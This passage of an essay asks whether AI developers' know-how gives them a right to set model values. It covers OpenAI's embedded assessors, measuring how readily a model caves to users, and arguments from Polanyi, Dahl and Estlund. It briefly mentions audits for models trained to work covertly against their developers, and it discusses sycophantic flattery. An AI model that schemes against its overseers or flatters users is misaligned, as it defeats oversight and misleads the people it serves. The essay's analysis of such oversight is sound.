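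OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

| Assessor | Task | Access to training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions |
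| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Relevant checkpoints, samples of what the model did in training, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of post-training alignment tests | Models, tests and results |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by analysing the models' internal activity | OpenAI's internal models and systems |

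So some evaluators now see much more than test results. Apollo can study what training rewarded and how OpenAI intervened, which is close to the knowledge at issue here. But its assessment is about covert disobedience and lasts four months. Goodfire's work comes closest to watching training as it happens, but it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. No published terms give an evaluator a part in choosing data or reward signals. METR's team at Anthropic could presumably ask about such choices, but the announcement doesn't establish that it attends the meetings where people make them.

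Limits on conversation between staff and outside assessors matter a lot for tacit knowledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, one of the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another safety research group, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

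thezvi argues that these terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. He reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in outside safety work, make the same criticism. Whatever the merits of the dismissals, they could make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor, and remarks that nobody planned to make are a large part of what a visitor hopes to hear.

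### Whether it is enough to speak the language

An outside body may not need people who can train a model. Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans distinguish "contributory expertise", the ability to do skilled work, from "interactional expertise", the ability to talk competently with the people who do that work without being able to do it. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners.

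Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists but had never built a detector or published physics in the field. He and a physicist in the field answered the same seven technical questions in writing, and nine other specialists compared their answers. Seven couldn't tell which came from the physicist, and two thought Collins was the physicist. The test was small and covered only answering questions, so it doesn't show that he could have found a fault in an experiment.

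Interactional expertise is probably more than enough for deciding what a model should do. A citizens' assembly could decide how frank the model should be with the café owner if someone explained the available options and their side effects. A regulator who questions developers needs more than such an explanation. If a company claimed that its reward signal can't favour flattery because user ratings have a low weight, an official with interactional expertise would know to ask how much more lenient the other rewards had become, and whether anyone had tested the changes together.

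She might still miss the filter that removes exclamation marks, because nobody would mention it in conversation. Someone who had trained models might find it by noticing odd behaviour and changing one part of the code at a time. In a comment to the US government, Anthropic (2023) argued that at least some auditors would need deep machine-learning experience. That seems right, but not all auditors would need it, so a body could employ a few people with contributory expertise and many who understand them.

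### An institute's own training runs

An institute can also get practice by training its own models. In 2025 the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team wrote a charter of values that drew on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus, and used it when training the models to answer contested questions. A public institution can therefore write down values and train them into a model, although Apertus was less capable than the leading commercial models.

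This route builds the skills that visits and documents convey poorly, because staff see the consequences of their own choices. It doesn't teach them what a company learned from its users or its largest runs, but an institute can benefit without matching a company's whole programme. Engineers who have spent a few months changing the values of small models should be better at reading a developer's records and asking its staff useful questions.

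### Obstacles to a transfer

Developers object that their methods are trade secrets. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. It also reports that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can matter for assessing risk. One solution is to tell a few trusted people and publish only their conclusions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose this kind of outside verification in *Frontier AI Auditing*, with secure access to non-public information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes one evaluator's precautions, which include testing security at least once a year and escalating alerts that remain unresolved for 12 hours.

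Confidential access works better for checking a model than for setting its values. METR could establish that a reward signal encourages flattery and tell the public. But if it couldn't explain which signal or how, the finding would be of little help to a public institute that wanted to train a franker model. A developer could license its methods to such an institute confidentially, but neither company has announced such a license.

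Knowledge also goes out of date. A log from 2022 won't cover the problems of merging ten specialist models. But some rules stay useful longer than recipes do. The forecasting formula that Chen, Lee and colleagues fitted still worked on stronger models than those used to build it. Records of failures may also keep some value, since a new team can check whether an old mistake still has the same effect. To keep the rest of its knowledge current, an outside body needs continuing access or continuing practice, and a four-month visit provides only brief access.

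People who work inside a company may come to see things its way, and they also have to judge the colleagues who teach them the craft. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But a review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned after the 2008 crisis found that its supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks.

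The companies also choose their evaluators. thezvi cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine, and OpenAI's announcement includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Rotating the evaluators' staff would also help, but each rotation removes someone who has just learned how the company works. It may be better to have a second team that stays outside the company and tests the finished model independently, though the first team can tell it where to look.

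Disclosure could also help people who want to make models worse. For example, anyone could apply Blank and colleagues' remedy for caving in reverse to make a model more compliant. But methods for giving a model a bad character, including a recipe for a malicious persona, are already public, so withholding similar ones would do little to prevent misuse. The case for secrecy is stronger where a method removes safeguards against dangerous requests, and developers could share those methods only with vetted evaluators.

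Staffing may be a harder obstacle to overcome than the cost of computing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading laboratory, because reading its internal documents would take up most of their time. His company sells security services, so he may have a commercial interest, but his point about the workload is hard to dispute.

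AI agents can do some of the reading. METR and a colleague from another non-profit had six days on site to investigate OpenAI's role in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and they relied on agents during the investigation. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators reported that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers and often missed key details. An evaluator who delegates reading to agents therefore still needs enough experience to notice their mistakes.

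The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers, too, may lack the data or expertise to test for highly specialised or classified risks. A government could offer that knowledge in exchange for training records, which would give a company a better reason to cooperate than simply being asked for its secrets.

### Changing how readily a model defers

Suppose a public institute wants to adapt an open model of 8 billion parameters so that it gives in less easily when a user objects. The institute first has to decide when the model should give in. For example, the model should change its advice if a café owner correctly points out that it has misread her accounts, but not if she only repeats that she believes in her plan.

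A test that counts only how often the model abandons correct answers would reward sheer stubbornness. The institute should measure both cases and look at the difference:

$$D = P(\text{model changes its answer} \mid \text{user is right}) - P(\text{model changes its answer} \mid \text{user is wrong}).$$

With invented figures, two ways of changing the model might compare like this:

| Version | Changes when user is right | Changes when user is wrong | $D$ |
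|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| First attempt | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second attempt | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The first attempt nearly eliminates caving but makes the model worse at telling a good objection from a bad one. Blank and colleagues reported a figure of 0.6% after swapping the labels, but it covers only cases where the model's first answer was correct, so it can't rule out this problem.

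The institute could use this rule to choose which models write its preference pairs. If the preferred writer caves 30% of the time and the rejected writer 10%, the logarithm of the ratio is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, and the trained model will probably cave more. If the rates are swapped, the value is −1.1, which should reduce caving. The institute would then add examples in which the user is right and the model changes its mind, and test several proportions of them.

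Thirty trial runs of ten hours on eight processors would take 2,400 processor-hours, or $4,800 at the price assumed earlier. Four engineers at an assumed $250,000 a year each would cost $1 million a year. Even a run the size of Olmo 3.1's, at about $300,000, would cost much less than the engineers.

Some of what the institute needs could arrive in a folder, and some couldn't:

| Requirement | Could someone supply it on paper or as files? |
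|---|---|
| A rule for when the model should defer | Yes, once the institute has decided it |
| The model's weights, training code and preference data | Yes, with permission to use them |
| Tests of good and bad objections | Yes, but the institute should write some new ones that the developer hasn't seen |
| Records of earlier attempts, including failures | Yes, if the developer kept them |
| The rule for choosing which models write the replies | Yes, it is already public |
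| Processors | No, the institute has to buy or rent them |
| Conversations with real users | Old ones partly, but not their reactions to the new model |
| Someone who can connect a change in tone with its cause | Only in part |

If the institute wanted to change a commercial model instead, it would also need the developer's permission and access to the systems that run the model. To write the rule and the tests, the institute would need knowledge of pensions, businesses and how people receive bad news, which it could find outside AI companies.

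The last requirement in the table would matter most when the measurements looked good. In the second attempt, the model might hold its position for the right reasons but start each reply with a slightly impatient sentence, which no test measures. Annotated transcripts from earlier runs would help an engineer recognise the tone. To find out whether it came from the new examples, the preference pairs or the length of training, she would have to change each one separately and read the results. After thirty small runs, she would probably know better where to look first.

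## Whether know-how gives a right to decide

Suppose the institute learned less than it had hoped from its thirty small runs, and that experienced developers can connect a model's tone with its cause in ways no outsider ever will. This grants the first five steps of the argument from know-how. Step 6 concludes that developers should therefore decide what a model's values are. That is a claim about authority, a right to make decisions that other people have to accept, and so far its only support is that developers have an ability others lack.

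### Why aims and means are hard to separate

The obvious objection to step 6 is that developers know how to train a model, but everyone the model affects should decide what it is trained for. The best reply is that nobody can fully state what a model should do before training one on a draft of that statement and seeing how it behaves.

Suppose a citizens' assembly decides that a model should tell people plainly when a plan is likely to fail. After training, a café owner gets a useful warning, but a widower who hopes to run a marathon in his wife's memory gets an estimate of his chances, which nobody in the assembly wanted. The engineers could limit the rule to financial plans, have the model ask whether the person wants an opinion, or let it offer sympathy first. Each fix changes what the rule means, and the engineers will make hundreds of them, mostly too small to refer back to anyone. After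 six months, the model follows a rule the assembly never discussed, although the engineers believe they only carried out its decision.

Robert Dahl opposed rule by experts, but one of his points supports this reply. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture adapted from his book on controlling nuclear weapons, Dahl argued that moral and factual questions about these weapons are intertwined. Whether a country may ever use them first depends partly on how likely a limited strike is to grow into all-out war. Two people who both think all-out war unjustifiable can disagree about first use because they estimate that risk differently. Whoever supplies the estimate therefore strongly influences the moral conclusion.

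So whoever runs the training shapes the aim, with or without permission. A defender of step 6 could add that it's more honest to give developers the authority openly than to pretend someone else is deciding.

### How a client keeps control

Architects also change what their clients want. A client asks for a glass wall, the drawings show that the room would overheat, and she settles for smaller windows and a courtyard. She couldn't have reached that choice alone, but it is still hers because she sees the drawings before anyone builds, can reject them, and can hire someone else. Client and architect have good reason to keep talking because aims change during the work, but that doesn't give the architect a right to choose the house.

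If choosing a model's aims well requires knowing what training does, then choosing its training well also requires knowing which aims are worth having. Developers have no special knowledge, for example, of how bereaved people want to be spoken to. Dahl thought that good policy always needs both moral understanding and technical knowledge.

An adviser can report what is feasible without choosing. Suppose a team trains four versions of a model and measures how many people with bad plans come away understanding the risk, and how many leave the conversation upset. The figures are invented:

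| Version | Understand the risk (%) | Leave upset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 4 |
| B | 70 | 10 |
| C | 65 | 15 |
| D | 90 | 30 |

The team can rule out C, because B is better on both measures. To choose among the others, someone has to decide how many warned users make up for one upset user. Call that number $\lambda$, and score each version as

$$\text{share who understand} - \lambda \times \text{share upset}.$$

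D wins if $\lambda$ is below 1, B if it is between 1 and about 3.3, and A if it is higher. People can't learn what $\lambda$ should be from experience in training models.

But an adviser can steer the choice by leaving things out. If $\lambda$ is 2, B scores 50, A scores 42 and D scores 30. A team that showed the outside body only A and D would get it to choose A without saying anything false. The team also chose the two measures, and the outside body might have cared more about a third, such as whether users felt free to ignore the advice.

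Dennis recounts that President Roosevelt decided on full-scale production of the atomic bomb only after a research programme had established whether a chain reaction would take place in uranium. The scientists found out what was possible, and an elected politician decided whether to do it. But Vannevar Bush, who ran the research effort, set up three National Academy of Sciences committees and went back to Roosevelt for approval only when the third reported that a bomb might be feasible fairly soon. Someone who controls which advice reaches the decision-maker, and when, has some of the decision-maker's power.

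An outside body can limit this power. It can choose some of the measures itself, ask for versions that nobody offered, and have a second team or an embedded evaluator check what the first team left out. These checks cost money and won't catch everything. Still, a client who suspects that her architect is hiding options has reason to get another opinion, but no reason to let him decide what to build.

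### Polanyi's defence of scientific freedom

Polanyi made a serious case that governments should leave experts alone. According to Hartl's *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* (2012), a 1935 conversation with the Soviet politician Nikolai Bukharin affected Polanyi deeply. Bukharin told him that science exists to serve practical economic needs and that pursuing truth for its own sake was futile.

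*The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares research to a giant jigsaw puzzle. Helpers finish fastest when they work in sight of one another and can respond as soon as someone else fits a piece. If one person directs them all, the group can do no better than that person could alone. Scientists similarly respond to each other's published results. Since nobody knows the finished picture, each step should fall to whoever is most competent to take it. Polanyi thought that the methods of inquiry pass only from master to apprentice, because nobody can fully state them. An official who had never been an apprentice would therefore lack the knowledge to direct the work.

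In January 1945, for example, Polanyi and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC programme and couldn't think of a single technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. That summer, the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped to compile the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. The Society recommended a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned this to him, although he was a professor of chemistry there. He concluded that outside authorities can't shape science, although they can kill it, as the Soviet Union had done with genetics for 25 years.

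The Royal Society episode is a single case, told by Polanyi, who had opposed the plan from the start. It shows only that a weak recommendation had little effect. The bomb is also an awkward example for him, because it came from a government programme organised for a chosen purpose. He did accept, though, that scientists might willingly work on public tasks in an emergency.

His argument is still a good warning about how to give instructions. Suppose a ministry, alarmed by flattering models, orders that a model must never change an answer because a user objects. An experienced engineer would probably expect the resulting model to ignore users who are right. Askell has a similar worry about always giving people in distress the same list of resources, since a rule that sounds kind can teach a model something the people who wrote it never considered. People who can't foresee what an instruction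 will do can cause harm, especially if they forbid engineers to depart from it. An outside body therefore has good reason to specify results and limits, leave most methods to the engineers, and change its instructions quickly when they go wrong.

Polanyi's argument doesn't extend easily from methods to values, or from universities to companies. He explicitly excluded industrial and government laboratories. The scientists he describes coordinate through published results, while developers keep many of theirs secret. He defends an authority that scientists exercise over one another's work, whereas a developer's decisions about candour affect people who have no part in the research.

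Polanyi thought the principle applied more widely. He imagined a whole society of independent explorers, which in the pursuit of excellence "offers no part to the popular will". Someone who accepts that could apply it to the values of AI models, but the result would be many developers trying different characters and learning from each other's mistakes. A company that set one character for the models most of the public uses would look more like the central authority Polanyi opposed.

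### Dahl on rule by experts

Dahl called the idea that the wisest should rule "guardianship", after the Guardians in Plato's *Republic*. He tested it on nuclear weapons because few subjects are so technical and none has such large consequences. True guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge, and the will to pursue the public good instead of their own. He saw no reason to think nuclear strategists had better moral judgement than other people, and suspected their specialised work might even dull it.

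He was not very impressed with their technical judgement either. When the United States put several warheads on each missile, many critics argued from common sense that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and by the time of his lecture the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to single warheads.

Dahl's clearest example comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. Another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The expected number saved is the same, since $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 600 = 200$, so calculation alone can't settle the choice. Most people prefer the first programme, but they switch when the same options are worded differently, and sophisticated respondents do so as often as naive ones. A developer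 faces a similar choice between a model that slightly annoys many users and one that very occasionally encourages someone to lose her savings. Good estimates of both risks would help, but they don't determine which risk to take.

*On Democracy* (Dahl, 1998) repeats an old adage that experts should be "on tap, not on top". A patient may have good reason to follow her doctor's recommendation, but she keeps the power to decide whether to have the treatment. Dahl did not object to delegating decisions, even important ones. In the 1985 lecture he distinguished delegated authority, which people can take back, from authority they have permanently given up. So for any arrangement with developers, one can ask whether anyone outside the company could reverse its choices.

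Dahl acknowledged that voters didn't control nuclear policy in practice. Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes him as writing in 1953 that the political processes of democracy "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy. In *On Democracy*, he says that relying on experts while keeping citizens politically equal is a serious problem for a democracy, but he leaves the problem aside. He gives strong reasons not to give experts final control, but little guidance on how to design the alternative.

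Dahl's argument also concerns states, which can force people to obey, while the café owner can close the chat and try another model. He says that choosing one's own doctor is different from being ruled. A developer could similarly argue that its users consent to the model's manner, or that a company may design its own product as it likes. These arguments are reasonable up to a point, but they don't depend on know-how, since a company that was bad at post-training could make them just as well. They are also weaker when people haven't chosen the model, for instance if the café owner's bank uses it to assess her loan.

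A national government does not automatically have the right to decide either. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, a later article on Dahl's subject, argues that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because they could harm many people who cannot vote there. A public institute in one country would face the same difficulty in setting the values of a model used in many countries.

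### Being right and being in charge

The political philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this gives them authority. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009). He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. In his view, a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's skill.

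The inference from know-how to a right to decide needs a further premise that connects knowledge with power. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund considers the obvious candidate, that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. If that were true, whether Catholics have a right to rule would depend on whether they are correct, and if they were powerful enough, they would not need to convince anyone else.

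Estlund proposes instead that expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of people could accept the claim to expertise. He leaves the crazy and the vicious out of that range but includes many people who are mistaken. A developer's claim that it can halve how often a model caves might meet this standard, since others can check it by experiment, but a claim to know best how considerate a model should be almost certainly wouldn't.

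Caplan replied, in Cato Unbound (2006), that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's objection, if it worked, would also defeat democracy and every other plausible system, and he thinks the theory needs a better definition of a reasonable objection. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique that is friendlier to Estlund's conclusion, finds that his argument blocks only some forms of rule by the knowledgeable. These are serious criticisms of Estlund's acceptability test, but a defender of step 6 who rejects the test still has to supply the missing premise.

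Estlund thinks competence matters. A coin toss treats everyone equally, since no one can influence the result, but nobody would accept it as a way to make laws. A jury's verdict binds people, within limits, even when it is wrong, partly because proper trials tend to reach the right answer. By the same reasoning, an outside body whose instructions regularly made models worse would have a weak claim to be obeyed, even if it had chosen its members fairly.

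The philosopher Jason Brennan makes a similar argument against universal suffrage. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post about his work, reports his view that uninformed and irrational people should not be allowed to vote. This kind of argument is about who is unfit to hold power, so it could be used against an ignorant ministry without relying on the expert/boss fallacy. But it wouldn't show that developers should decide instead, and the ministry could become fit by taking good advice.

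The more tacit an engineer's knowledge is, the harder it is for others to see why they should defer to her. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's instructions have no authority over people who find it at least as easy to weigh the reasons themselves as to work out what the instructions require. If an engineer can't explain her judgement, her instructions may be hard to apply to new cases, and others have less to check. They could record her predictions and come to trust her, as the Glasgow physicists came to trust Checkhov. A good record would justify relying on her predictions about the effects of training, but it would not be evidence about which effects to want.

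### Technical questions and political decisions

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) try to give experts and the public separate parts in the same decision. They start from the fact that politicians often have to decide before scientists agree. Letting more people take part makes such decisions more legitimate, but someone then has to say how far participation should extend. Collins and Evans answer case by case, and sometimes they favour less public involvement.

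In a later paper, *The politics and policy of the Third Wave*, Collins, Weinel and Evans (2010) oppose "technological populism", roughly the idea that public opinion should settle technical questions too. They recommend asking and answering as many technical questions as is reasonable, and publicising the answers as widely as possible, before making the decision, which they regard as always political.

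Whether post-training a model on 2,000 examples of frank answers makes it colder to grieving users is a technical question. Experts can answer it by measurement, and an assembly that disliked the result couldn't overrule it. Whether the extra frankness is worth the coldness is a political question, so a company couldn't present the trade-off it preferred as a measurement.

Because a value changes meaning during training, though, one technical phase followed by one political phase wouldn't be enough. Developers would have to train a version, publish what it does, get a decision from an outside body and train again. That is slow, so the outside body would have to reserve it for larger changes. Choosing which technical questions to ask is also partly political, as the lack of a sycophancy test before the GPT-4o update suggests. The public therefore needs some say in what experts measure and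 in what to do about the results.

### If a public body hired the whole team

If a public body hired a developer's entire post-training team by offering better pay, the engineers would work for the public instead of the company. They would bring all their tacit knowledge with them but none of the company's files.

Something like this has happened on a small scale. Dennis describes how the physicist Merle Tuve brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure that his institution's new cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, would work. It would be odd to infer that the graduate's skill came with a right to decide what the institution studied.

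Suppose the team that post-trains a company's model moves to a public body. If authority followed know-how, the right to set the model's values would move with the team, even though the company would still own the model, serve the same users and answer for the same harms. If half the team then left for a rival, they would presumably take half the authority with them, and a hostile government could get all of it by hiring everyone.

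A defender of step 6 could accept this, but then the authority always belonged to the engineers, not the company. They would also be entitled to overrule the public body that now employs them, just as they could have overruled their chief executive. Few people who think developers should decide seem likely to want that.

A better reply is that the organisation as a whole holds the know-how. The engineers relied on colleagues, records and user data that stayed behind, much as weapons designers relied on machinists and reviewers. But if the public body also bought copies of the records, rented the same computers and hired the other staff, anyone who still thought the company should decide would need a reason other than know-how, such as ownership, its contracts with users, or its legal responsibility for what the model does. Any of these might be a good reason, but it would need its own defence.

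Critics also have to explain why many people would feel that the public body had a better claim to set a model's values on Monday, after hiring the team, than on Friday, although its mandate hadn't changed. One explanation is that the body always had the right to decide but could not use it well until it had competent staff. Another is that a mandate gives a body no right to make decisions it is bound to get wrong, so some know-how is a condition of authority. Estlund's remarks about juries lend some support to the second explanation. In either case, the body would still need a law or an agreement to have a claim over the company's own model, but it could set the values of a model of its own.

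The company that has lost its staff presumably keeps whatever right it had to decide how blunt its model should be, but it would be reckless to retrain and release the model before replacing them. Skill seems to matter here because whoever acts has a duty to be competent first, and that duty would apply to a ministry as much as to a company.

### Which objection bears on which step

| Step | Objection that bears on it | What survives if the objection succeeds |
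|---|---|---|
| 1. Setting values well requires foresight | Tests and repeated attempts may replace foresight | Developers may still learn faster from each attempt |
| 2. The foresight is tacit | People can turn some of it into rules, records and measurements | A remainder that nobody has yet written down |
| 3. Tacit knowledge passes only through practice | Software agents can carry skill in a form that people can copy | Practice may still be the best way for people to learn |
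| 4. Only developers have the practice | Public institutes can train models and hire staff | Developers have more experience of the largest runs |
| 5. The advantage is intrinsic | It shrinks when outsiders get staff, records and computers | A lead that lasts as long as access stays restricted |
| 6. Developers should decide | Estlund's missing premise, Dahl's distinction between advising and ruling, the architect's client, and the hired team | A strong claim to be consulted and to choose methods |

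The argument for step 6 based on aims changing during training is also hard to reconcile with step 1. If developers discover what a value means only when a trained model surprises them, they didn't foresee it. They can still claim to see the surprise first and understand it best, which is a good reason for others to consult them.

The objections to step 6 don't depend on the objections to the other steps. Someone could believe that developers have an intrinsic advantage and still deny that it entitles them to choose everyone's values. A person who rejects the first five steps could also defend a company's right to decide because it owns the model, and then it wouldn't matter whether the knowledge was tacit.
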